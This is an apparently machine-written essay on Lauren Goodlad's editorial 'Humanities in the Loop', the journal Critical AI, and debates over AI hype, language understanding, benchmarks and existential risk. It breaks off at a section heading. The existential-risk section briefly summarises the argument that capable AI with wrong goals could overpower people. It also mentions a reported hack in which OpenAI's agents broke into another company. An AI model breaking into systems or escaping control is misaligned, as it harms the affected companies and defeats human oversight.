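# Lauren Goodlad's "Humanities in the Loop" and the journal Critical AI's critique of AI hype

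## The editorial and the journal it opened

"Humanities in the Loop" is the editorial that introduces the first issue of *Critical AI*, an academic journal that Duke University Press has published since October 2023. Lauren M. E. Goodlad, the journal's cofounder and editor, is a professor of English at Rutgers University in New Jersey and a scholar of Victorian literature. In the editorial, she explains what "critical AI" means and why the humanities should be part of discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The journal is part of critical AI studies, a field in which scholars use the methods of the humanities and social sciences to examine AI's history, concepts, economics and social effects.

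The first issue came out eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adjust with human feedback and other training. In her later essay *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad writes that scholars have increasingly answered the call for "humanities in the loop" since ChatGPT's release. In the spring of 2023, a series of public warnings, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, brought existential risk into the news. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It overlaps with AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape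 human control. AI safety is broader because it also covers serious harms that fall well short of extinction.

"Hype" also needs a definition, because nearly everyone in these debates accuses somebody else of it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses the philosopher Placani's definition: "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Goodlad uses the word more broadly. In 2026 she wrote of "technodeterministic hype", which presents AI's adoption as inevitable. A sales pitch can be hype in this sense even if everything it claims about capabilities is true. AI hype therefore includes both claims that exceed the evidence and claims that adoption is inevitable. These call for different replies, because a test can show whether a model does what its seller promised but not that a school has to buy it.

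### A Victorianist and a working group

Before *Critical AI*, Goodlad was best known for her work on the nineteenth century. *The Lifecycle of Writing Subjects*, a University of Virginia Library notice for one of her talks, lists her book on realism and sovereignty, *The Victorian Geopolitical Aesthetic*, and an article on "distant reading" (using computers to study large numbers of books) in the age of AI.

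Goodlad, a Victorianist, explains her interest in AI through the history of statistics in *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, a Rutgers University interview from autumn 2023. Some of the methods behind today's systems are more than a century old, and she traces linear regression to Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin who worked on "anthropometrics", the measurement of human characteristics, and who coined the word "eugenics". This account is slightly too simple, because Galton gave regression its name, but astronomers were fitting lines to data by the method of least squares in the first decade of the 1800s. A method's origins also don't determine whether somebody is using it well today. Still, it's easy to see why a person who knows that history would take notice when a company offers to rank job applicants by number.

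By 2026, Goodlad's answer focused more on economics. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), a question-and-answer piece from the University of California Press, she compares the AI boom with the enclosure of common land, the exploitation of factory workers, and the monopolies in railroads, oil and steel that legislators eventually curbed. She adds that readers of Dickens and Trollope are very familiar with speculative bubbles.

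Goodlad was interested early on in who controls the technology. Her letter *To the Editor* of *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, was about GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, and OpenAI's exclusive license of it to Microsoft. She wrote that companies and investors might dream of replacing schools with chatbots. If that happened, she argued, it would be because "democracy failed," not because of students' wishes or the technology's merits.

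The group behind the journal, Critical AI @ Rutgers, began in 2018 according to the Rutgers interview, but in 2021 according to *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, Owen Leonard's (2024) survey of American projects in the field. It started as a working group at the university's Center for Cultural Analysis and later became an established initiative with a steering committee and support from the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, so 2018 is probably when the working group began and 2021 when the initiative did. The members' founding complaint was that people increasingly talk about making AI "ethical", "democratic" and "human-centered" while humanities scholars seldom shape the discussion.

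Leonard records a grant of $24,970 to Goodlad from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, for October 2021 to September 2022. The NEH also sponsored workshops that the group held with the Australian National University in 2021. Larger grants followed from the Mellon Foundation and others. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled an NEH grant in April 2025, according to UCHRI's biographical page *Lauren Goodlad*.

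### "Data Worlds"

The Australian connection carried over into the journal. Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at the Australian National University, edited the first issue with Goodlad under the title "Data Worlds". Rutgers University's *Critical AI* announcement gives the contents:

- an introductory essay by Bode and Goodlad
- an essay by Christopher Newfield that calls for "epistemic equality", or equal standing among ways of knowing
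- a manifesto by the artist Sam Lavigne on "scrapism", the practice of collecting material from the web by program for artistic and critical ends
- an interview with Sasha Costanza-Chock, a theorist of design justice (an approach in which the people whom a technology affects take part in designing it)
- review essays by Heather Love, Seth Perlow and France Winddance Twine

The volume also included a close study of business culture. *Thick Description for Critical AI* (2023) examines start-ups, financial technology and digital capitalism by attending to bodies, materials and the senses.

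This issue has two introductions that are easy to confuse. Goodlad alone wrote "Humanities in the Loop", which introduces the journal. She and Bode wrote the other, which introduces the theme of data. In it they set out "data positivism", their name for the belief that more data brings more certain knowledge, regardless of what the data leave out.

Duke University Press describes the journal as rooted in critical methods from the humanities, social sciences and arts, and as a partner to technologists, policy makers, teachers, community organizers and entrepreneurs. The list of editors partly supports this description. The associate editors include Emily Bender, a computational linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots"; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist; and Matthew Stone, who works on language processing at Rutgers. Authors must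 write for readers outside their own specialty and disclose any use of AI, and the journal refuses work that a language model has substantially written. The journal comes out twice a year and reached its fourth volume in 2026.

### From "human" to "humanities"

Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person checks or corrects an automated system while it runs. *Reframing AI with the Digital Humanities* (2024) gives an example from the Marshall Project, a newsroom that covers criminal justice, which was reviewing prison policies that ban books. People pulled the interesting text out of the policies, a language model processed it, and people then verified the output. This approach is worthwhile only when the checking is no more laborious or prone to error than doing the whole job by hand.

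The checker in such a loop can reject a bad result, but in that role she has no say over whether the newsroom should use a language model, whether the model's developer should have asked permission before collecting its training text, or what a good account of a book ban would look like. Somebody settled those matters before she started. Changing "human" to "humanities" makes them the subject of discussion.

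Goodlad told the University of California Press in 2026 that if "humanities in the loop" means anything, it means that researchers, educators, students and the public need to take an active part in making their own futures, while tech leaders and investors may believe that they alone decide what counts as progress. This group is much larger than the faculty of an English department, and "humanities" is arguably the wrong word for it. In engineering, a person in the loop can stop the machine at a definite point. Goodlad says who should take part, but she doesn't identify such a point, name a body with the power to use it, or explain how the participants would get their way.

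### The argument in 2023

University College Dublin's *Biases in AI*, a page of teaching resources, summarizes the editorial as an explanation of what "critical AI" means and why the humanities need to be part of the conversation. In a sentence Leonard quotes, Goodlad wants the journal to connect the kind of critical thinking learned in fields such as literary study with the work of technologists and anyone else who sees interdisciplinary research as a tool for "building accountable technology in the public interest". The word "building" suggests that Goodlad does not want people to stop making these systems.

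Goodlad explained the reasoning at more length in the Rutgers interview, published the month after the journal. The steps below come from that interview, not the editorial.

Goodlad starts with the term "artificial intelligence", which many people still associate with science fiction, while companies and researchers now apply it to a "dizzying array" of real technologies. This mismatch leads to misunderstanding and hype. She says that AI usually means "data-driven predictive analytics", software that finds patterns in past records and uses them to make predictions. That describes a hiring filter or a credit score very well, but a chatbot less well, since the model predicts the next piece of text while the user wants an answer. By 2026 she had shifted her focus slightly to who does the naming, calling "AI" Big Tech's preferred label for marketing huge statistical models.

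Goodlad says that being "critical" means doing research with the judgment to ask relevant questions and pursue them rigorously. It doesn't necessarily mean being negative or even skeptical.

Then come the objections. AI's enthusiasts, in her view, have mostly left questions such as what it means to be "intelligent", "conscious" or "human" unasked, or have answered them from narrow technical perspectives. As a claim about marketing departments this seems fair. As a claim about the field it's shakier: Alan Turing opened his famous 1950 paper by asking whether machines can think, and philosophers have argued over his answer ever since. (Goodlad could reply that Turing promptly swapped the question for a test, which is the sort of narrowing she has in mind.)

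Her complaint about goals is harder to answer. Enthusiasts praise AI as "disruptive" but seldom say what the disruption is for. Sellers offer "solutions" without clearly understanding the problem. From a critical perspective, the questions are what kind of progress is on offer, for whom, and with what effects. Better models don't resolve this objection, because a system can work exactly as its maker intended and still serve a purpose that the people it affects never chose.

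She also objects that many predictions are "notoriously biased" against people and cultures that the training data exclude or marginalize. She cites no cases in the interview, but well-known ones by then included a hiring platform that weeded out women's résumés and a facial recognition system that labeled a Black teenager a criminal.

As a remedy, Goodlad proposes that the humanities and interpretive social sciences work with other AI researchers to study the technology's social, educational and environmental effects, so that its designers make it work for communities. The group had already written guidance for Rutgers faculty who had to teach in a "climate of chatbots" and held a public symposium on October 6, 2023. It was also planning an institute on design justice at the University of Pretoria for the following July.

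Existential risk doesn't come up in the interview. Goodlad comes closest to the subject in *Now the Humanities Can Disrupt "AI"*, an essay she wrote with Samuel Baker for the magazine *Public Books* after ChatGPT's release. They write that machine "intelligence" bears little resemblance to human thought, and that people who "gush over" AI and people who fear it both wrongly compare the two. They don't ask teachers to get rid of ChatGPT. They argue that since the program does not make humanistic work unnecessary, scholars should join the discussions where entrepreneurs are already making their pitch.

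### A field in formation

The name "Critical AI" was already in use when Goodlad's journal launched. Four months earlier, in June 2023, the quarterly *American Literature* ran a special issue on the subject, introduced by Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee's *Critical AI: A Field in Formation* (2023). Raley sits on the advisory board of Goodlad's journal, so these are allies. Raley and Rhee concede that the term "AI" is reductive and even absurd, but they keep it as shorthand for an assemblage of technologies, social practices and ideology. For them, being critical means getting close to "the thing itself" and acquiring some hands-on expertise.

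Raley and Rhee open with an artwork, Anna Ridler's *Myriad (Tulips)*. Ridler took thousands of photographs of tulips over three months, labeled each by hand with notes such as "dead" or "some stripes", and exhibited them. She then used them to train a program that generates pictures of tulips that never existed. Raley and Rhee contrast the work with ImageNet, the large image database behind much of the progress in machine vision, which anonymous online workers helped label. Ridler's exhibition lets visitors see the labor and judgment calls that go into a dataset, which are normally hidden from ImageNet's users.

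A scholar of critical AI needs three kinds of literacy on this account. Technical literacy covers the nuts and bolts of code. Sociocultural literacy lets her analyze AI's relation to capital and to a new managerial class, and historical literacy takes in neural networks, cybernetics, probability and gaming. Raley and Rhee close with five lines of inquiry:

1. the history of AI
2. the category of the human
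3. how AI systems classify and produce knowledge
4. rhetoric and aesthetics
5. interpretability, or why a model produced a given output

The last is an invitation to literary critics, whose trade is interpretation, to join a problem that computer scientists also work on.

Both programs hold that AI has a history, and both want to dispel its mystique. Raley and Rhee mostly ask what a scholar must know and be able to do, while Goodlad is at least as interested in who gets to decide, a question that knowing how to read code won't answer.

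Some of the sharpest criticism of the field comes from people close to it. Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal (2024) identify three bad habits. Scholars make too much of individual samples, basing a whole theory on one odd output. They rely on theoretical frameworks built for earlier kinds of computing, and they are preoccupied with a simple cause-and-effect picture of how algorithms do harm. The first habit seems the most dangerous for anyone who wants to expose hype, because a bad answer from one model on one day is weak evidence about what such models can do in general, and even weaker evidence about what the next model can do.

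Leonard worries that scholars of critical AI stake their credibility on the thesis that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, yet depend on public excitement about AI to interest funders. In 2024 the NEH awarded $2.72 million to five new research centers on AI, when, by his account, many existing projects had little to show the public beyond event listings. He advises scholars to be specific about the technology, for instance by writing "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is". Goodlad's journal similarly tells contributors to discuss particular applications in their contexts, and allows "AI" in quotation marks for the popular sense of the word.

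## What chatbots do with language, and what counts as hype

Critics of AI hype tend to make several complaints at once. Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2025), a guide for instructors that Goodlad helped to draft two years earlier, contains four of them within a few pages:

1. "AI" is a loose and misleading name that helps companies sell things.
2. Large language models don't understand language.
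3. Companies oversell what their systems can do.
4. The systems depend on badly paid workers, on data that companies took without consent, and on the power of a few very large firms.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a company could pay its workers well, get permission for all its data and still sell a useless chatbot, and a system that understood nothing could still put translators out of work.

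### The name

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They wanted to work on programming languages, neural networks, computational complexity and several other topics. In Bender's reading, they needed a name that would tie these topics together for a funder and set the work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now apply the term to protein prediction, chess programs, face matching, machine translation and chatbots. Bender argues that using one name for all of these suggests a single thing that can learn anything, when they are separate systems that engineers built for separate purposes.

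That describes 2016 better than 2026. A face matcher and a protein predictor still have little in common, but one language model now translates, writes software and works on mathematics. Nobody built it for just one of those jobs, and its flexibility didn't come from the name.

The complaint is still useful because it makes people say which technology they mean. Goodlad told the University of California Press in August 2026 that finding patterns in carefully chosen datasets may well help with climate data, radiology and new drugs. She objects to generative AI, which produces text and images, and especially to the rush to put chatbots into classrooms and workplaces. In *Introduction*, which opens an essay series that includes a piece by Goodlad, Fisher is just as critical of the label but finds that none of the contributors rejects the technology out of hand.

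### Language as something people do

Goodlad's argument about understanding starts with Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures shaped structural linguistics. Saussure separated *langue*, the system of signs that speakers of a language share, from *parole*, what people do when they speak or write. Each sign combines a signifier, the sound or written form ("tree"), with a signified, the concept of a tree.

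Put together from her essay on active language and the 2026 interview, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A sign joins a signifier to a signified.
2. A language model trains on signifiers alone.
3. People use language because they have something to say and want somebody to recognize what they mean.
4. A statistical model of signifiers has nothing it wants to say.
5. So it doesn't understand language as people do.

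The third step comes largely from Herbert Clark, a psycholinguist whose book *Using Language* (1996) builds on the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin. For Clark, speech, writing and gesture are all actions that people take together. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Do chatbots have language* gives the example of two housemates discussing what to make for dinner. They share a goal and an understanding of their situation. When a chatbot produces a recipe, the reader alone supplies the meaning.

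Goodlad also takes a phrase from Jacques Derrida, *vouloir-dire*, which is French for "to mean" and literally "to want to say". Goodlad thinks that literary critics have misremembered him. Derrida turned toward *parole*, in its written form, but his American followers in the 1980s treated literary texts as if they were self-contained systems, and the habit stuck. A critic trained this way studies finished texts and has little to say about how they are written, which is awkward now that a machine can produce finished texts by the million.

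The second step, about signifiers, draws on the linguist Zelig Harris, who taught Noam Chomsky. Harris is the source of the "distributional hypothesis", the idea that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Goodlad argues that language models are closer to Harris's idea than to Saussure's *langue*. *Langue* is an idealized picture of a whole language, whereas a model is a statistical product of one particular body of text that human workers have then heavily adjusted.

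### Counting neighbors

A very small case shows how much a program can learn from form alone. Suppose it has four sentences to work with:

- the cat drank milk
- the dog drank water
- the cat chased the ball
- the dog chased the ball

The program counts which words stand directly before and after each word.

| Word | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| cat | the (2) | drank (1), chased (1) |
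| dog | the (2) | drank (1), chased (1) |
| milk | drank (1) | nothing |
| water | drank (1) | nothing |
| ball | the (2) | nothing |

"Cat" and "dog" have identical rows, and so do "milk" and "water". The program has put the animals together and the drinks together without any information about animals or drinks.

It can also write sentences that weren't among the original four, such as "the dog drank milk". "The" occurs six times, and "cat", "dog" and "ball" each follow it twice, so the chance of "dog" after "the" is 1/3. "Drank" follows "dog" half the time, and "milk" follows "drank" half the time. If every sentence starts with "the", the chance of "the dog drank milk" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. "The dog drank water", which was one of the original four, has the same chance, and the counts don't show which of the two ever happened.

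If we replaced "cat" with "blick" throughout, "milk" with "dax", and so on for every word, all the counts would stay the same. A program that has only the counts therefore can't determine whether the sentences are about cats. This is the intuition behind Goodlad's remark that models train on signifiers but not signs.

This toy program looks back only one word, so it could also write "the cat chased the cat drank milk". A large language model uses thousands of earlier words and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes embeddings as highly sophisticated co-occurrence statistics. The two programs therefore work in related ways, although a difference in scale this large may also be a difference in kind.

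### The parrot and its critics

The best-known version of the argument, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It warned that people tend to read meaning into machine-made text that has none, and that this misleads researchers as well as the public. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the paper describes a language model as stitching together forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". In her lecture slides, Bender cites Clark to contrast this with human conversation, in which two people build a shared model of the world. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she insists that she has never said "AI is a stochastic parrot". The phrase referred to language models that people use to produce text.

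Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA had already shown in 1966 that a few simple rules can lead people to read meaning into a program's output. For example, its rules turned "You hate me" into a question about why the user thought so. Researchers call the resulting trust the ELIZA effect.

*The House of Polly*, a newsletter essay, relays one of several good replies, which disputes the premise about signifiers. It argues that many models now train on images as well as text, and that people's feedback on their answers ties them to a world outside the text. Goodlad treats the same feedback as evidence that the models depend on human help. Both could be right, since children also need a great deal of correction, and it is part of how they learn what words mean.

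Saussure's theory also supports the phrase "signifiers but not signs" less than it seems to. He held that a concept gets its value from its differences from other concepts in the system. If so, a model that has captured how thousands of words relate to one another has captured something of the signified, and the phrase separates signifiers from signs too sharply.

*Do LLMs normalise or idealise*, a blog post about Ryan Heuser's work on machine poetry, reports that models' poems rhyme far more often, and scan more regularly, than human poems of any period. The tendency is stronger in chatbots than in the base models they are built on. If models only repeated their training data, as the word "parrot" implies, their poems would rhyme about as often as human poems do.

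Humanities scholars disagree about what chatbots do with language. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) opens its list of claims with "Models make words, but people make meaning", which is close to Goodlad's view. Kommers and colleagues, many of them also from the humanities, say that these systems do a kind of interpretation, though not the human kind, since a model keeps revising its reading of each word in light of the whole passage and its reading of the passage in light of each word. Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, worries instead that critics, in explaining what lies beneath the text, may miss how machine text that passes for human writing changes the way people make meaning.

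Whether chatbots understand language depends largely on what "understand" means. If it means wanting to tell somebody something, a system without wants doesn't understand, and no exam result could show otherwise. If it means using words correctly, following an argument and noticing where it fails, then understanding comes in degrees and people can test for it. Goodlad's 2026 claim is worded fairly carefully. She says that models don't understand language "the way the person reading this interview does", which is probably true but leaves open whether they understand it in some other way.

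### What a system can do without understanding

Even if Goodlad is right, the models could still succeed at hard intellectual work. A pocket calculator does long division better than anybody without understanding anything.

Mathematics offers a much stronger case. Bender's encyclopedia article quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, whose research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis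 Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. The proof-checking program Lean has also certified it. The model can't have copied the proof from its training text, because no one had proved the conjecture before.

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how its author arrived at it. Most writing has no such checker, so the worry about truth is more warranted there. The Rutgers guide cites a 2025 *Columbia Journalism Review* test of AI research tools in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signaled doubt only fifteen times. Those numbers are dated because models have changed since. As in the cat-and-dog example, the underlying problem is that a text predictor can fail to distinguish a true sentence from a plausible one.

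There are also tasks for which the quality of the text is irrelevant. The guide suggests that teachers discuss "Dear Sydney", a 2024 Google advertisement in which a father has a chatbot help write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Even a flawless letter would be a poor fan letter because the girl didn't say it, and no improvement in the model would change that. Clark's theory explains this very well.

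### More data and less friction

Goodlad objects not only to the industry's view of language but also to its data positivism, the faith in ever more data that she and Bode criticized in the first issue. A survey of a million people in one city would measure opinion there very precisely but provide almost no information about opinion in the countryside, and adding another million city residents would not help.

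Training data has gaps and slants of this kind. The guide cites Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models reproduced archaic stereotypes about speakers of African American English, as negative as any that researchers had recorded from people before the civil rights movement. The guide also takes from *Stochastic Parrots* the term "documentation debt", which refers to the problem of undocumented training data. If a developer keeps no record of the data, outsiders can't trace a stereotype's source or hold anyone responsible for it.

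Goodlad applies the idea to scaling "laws", which she calls pseudo-scientific. This goes too far, because scaling laws describe a measured pattern: a model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power. They don't show that a low enough error amounts to human-level intelligence, and her objection is sound against people who claim it does. She also says that talk of scale hides the data's origin in people speaking to one another at particular times and places, for their own reasons.

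Goodlad and Matthew Stone use the phrase "myth of frictionless knowing" for a related mistake, which is to count more output in less time as a gain in knowledge. Their example is that some scholars now have language models generate data that they would once have painstakingly collected and analyzed. On this view, much of the learning came from that slow work, since a researcher who reads two hundred letters notices things she wasn't looking for.

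Some friction, though, such as alphabetizing a bibliography, just wastes time, and the theory needs a way to distinguish it from friction that teaches something. Goodlad hints at one when she allows that automation may suit certain auditing work, or computer science courses once students have the core skills.

### How well the systems work

In the August 2026 interview, Goodlad made two testable claims about the models' ability to replace workers. She said that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace, and that they "rarely can replace" those workers on any budget. She also said that she firmly stands behind almost every sentence in her journal's 2024 special issue on language models.

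Goodlad and Stone edited that issue, which came out in two parts in April and October 2024 with the subtitle "Beyond Chatbot-K". The subtitle mocks version numbers, which they think tech companies mythologize to make progress look unstoppable. Goodlad noted that GPT-5 was one of OpenAI's least impressive launches.

Parts of the issue will hold up however the models change, because better software won't settle questions such as whether anyone should animate photographs of the dead. The extract that Rutgers University published from Maurice Wallace and Matthew Peeler's essay "Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice" starts with a genealogy website's feature that makes the faces in old photographs blink and smile.

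The evidence has gone against the suspicion that rapid progress is mostly a sales story. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. One disappointing launch is very weak evidence against a change that large. Giving it much weight would be an example of what Offert and Dhaliwal call "benchmark casuistry", the bad habit of relying too much on single samples.

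So "rarely" was a fair word for this kind of work in the autumn of 2025, but it no longer is. But a freelance project is smaller than a job, because employees also decide what is worth doing, deal with clients and answer for mistakes. And a client who gave Fable 5.2 every project would get substandard work more than half the time.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, provides the best evidence for Goodlad's side. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff tested six recent models on tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also preferred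 their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

A writing teacher would predict weaknesses much like these. They are also the weaknesses of a mediocre junior researcher, who can do far more than a machine that merely mimics text.

The economic evidence favors Goodlad even more. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. That is a poor result given the enormous investment in AI, and it supports her view that spending has run ahead of results. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because they improved a lot while the figure stayed flat. This suggests that something else is holding profits back, perhaps the time it takes to reorganize work around a new tool. Her point about running costs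 may well hold for particular jobs, but prices change.

### Harm from AI that works

The objections about labor, consent and power would hold even if the models worked well. According to the Rutgers guide, millions of low-paid workers label data and rate outputs at high speed, and some in the global south have to read traumatic material. The guide concludes that these workers produce the illusion of automated intelligence and not the reality, which combines a complaint about labor with one about what the models can do. If the workers' ratings improve a chatbot's answers, the improvement is real, and the wrong lies in how companies pay and treat the workers. On consent, the *New York Times* has accused OpenAI of free-riding on its journalism, and the newspaper has more reason to object if ChatGPT is more useful.

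Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object to this whole style of criticism in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They define hype as a "lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They argue that if all such lies vanished, hardly any problem would be solved.

Blix and Glimmer are most convincing on wages. A threat to replace workers pushes pay down as long as replacement is possible, even if the replacement is worse. They compare cheap AI-assisted services to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over large markets with lower-quality goods at much lower prices. On this account, an employer needs only a cheap, passable model, not one that equals a good paralegal.

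They also discuss "Catch and Revoke", a State Department program that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of noncitizens. The software makes mistakes, but criticizing only its accuracy assumes that the department wanted accuracy. They argue that if officials want more deportations and less dissent, a false match serves both aims, because everyone then has reason to fear being next.

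This seems right about the wage threat and plausible about the visas, though the point about visas depends on a reading of officials' motives. Deflation is still useful, and Blix and Glimmer agree that false claims need correcting. A defendant wrongly identified by a face-matching program can use its error rate in court, and a school board needs to know whether a tutoring program teaches anything. Blix and Glimmer also use deflation themselves when they write that AI tools are by design "incapable of not bullshitting", though a system whose proofs must pass the proof checker Lean is a counterexample.

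Goodlad is less exposed to the objection than a critic who only checks sales claims, because her idea of hype includes the pretense that adoption is inevitable. But her remark that models can rarely replace workers is fully open to it. If she is wrong about that, her case about labor and concentrated power gets stronger, since model owners would have far more leverage over everyone else. And learning that a machine doesn't understand French does little to help a translator who has lost half her income to it because it is cheaper and only slightly worse.

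## Existential risk and the charge of distraction

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter. As *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) recounts, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter's questions covered ordinary social harms, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as the extraordinary risk of humanity losing control of its civilization.

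The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a much shorter warning on May 30. Its signatories urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The warning was 22 words long and had over 350 signatories, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The newsletter issue *AI #14* noted that the heads of all three leading labs had signed.

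The usual argument that AI poses an existential risk is that companies may soon build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to make sure such systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could overpower us. People could also deliberately misuse these systems.

Goodlad's editorial, published that October, criticizes both the selling of AI and talk of AI as a threat to human existence. Her group's later teaching guide emphasizes "actually existing harms", and Critical AI @ Rutgers suggests that teachers have students compare real chatbots with the fictional AI of *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*. The guide applies the charge of distraction to optimistic speculation, arguing that promises that future AI will fix the climate draw attention away from the electricity data centers use now. It also describes language models as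 "misaligned" for reliable human use. AI safety researchers use that word for systems that don't behave as people want.

In her August 2026 interview with the University of California Press, Goodlad warned of a "perilous concentration of power" among a few tech oligarchs who want to buy elections and forestall regulation. She didn't mention extinction. According to Critical AI's *SNEAK PREVIEW* (2026), her introduction to the journal's October 2026 issue, "Intromaxxing", covers current events ranging from the craze for "token-maxxing" (roughly, running up as much AI use as possible) to the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company.

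Other critics have made most of the detailed case against the warnings.

### Warnings as advertising

The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow argues in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* that the people behind the big AI companies gain from frightening everyone. Open Humanities (2026), in *It’s the End of the World as We Know It*, summarizes the reasoning: a technology that could kill us all must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors like to own extraordinarily powerful things. The newsletter also questions the timing of recent warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, when an Anthropic safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown.

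Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument in their book *The AI Con*. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its "doomers" as flip sides of the same coin, since both assume that the technology is tremendously powerful. The philosopher Émile P. Torres blames longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. In the Popular Science article *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that longtermists had hyped human-level AI as a savior, billionaires believed them, and the same people now fear what the companies are building.

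The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats sellers' claims but responds to them with dread instead of excitement. For example, a critic who warns that chatbots will soon control everybody's opinions has accepted the marketing claim that chatbots are very persuasive. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend the worry to protesters. They argue that protesting against "AI" as though it were a single agent reinforces corporate hype and power, because the term doesn't refer to any one thing.

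Even if this account of the companies' motives is right, it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Suppose someone thinks there's a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that an AI company would issue a warning with 80% probability whether or not the danger was real. When the warning comes, her estimate should stay at 10%, because the company's interest has made the warning worthless as evidence.

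Suppose instead that the warning comes from somebody with little to gain, who would give it with 60% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. Her estimate should rise to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), which is 25%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether anyone outside the companies is worried, and plenty of people are. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the risk, as the *Jacobin* article *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports. That October, he and Bengio were listed first on a paper that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". David Krueger, a professor of AI who had a role in the Center for AI Safety's statement, told the podcast For Humanity that we have less than five years to change course.

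People who have not spent their careers in AI also give these warnings. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to *AI #185*. Sanders is not trying to attract investment for Anthropic. Writing from the left, Villarreal (2026) grants in *Marxism in the Age of AI* that there is a bubble and that nobody should take the labs' claims at face value. He still thinks that the technology is on course for human-level AI "with all the associated risks", and that left-wing skepticism has distorted many otherwise hard-nosed analyses.

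The critics can reasonably reply that these people may not be independent witnesses. Sanders's panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" featured Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treat the panel as a stage in the senator's "descent into doomerism". If everyone got the idea from the same few people, a hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than they seem. But that is a reason to examine those few people's argument, and calling it advertising doesn't do that. Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of the industry, count "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits of criticism that they find dangerously inadequate.

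### Attention as a scarce good

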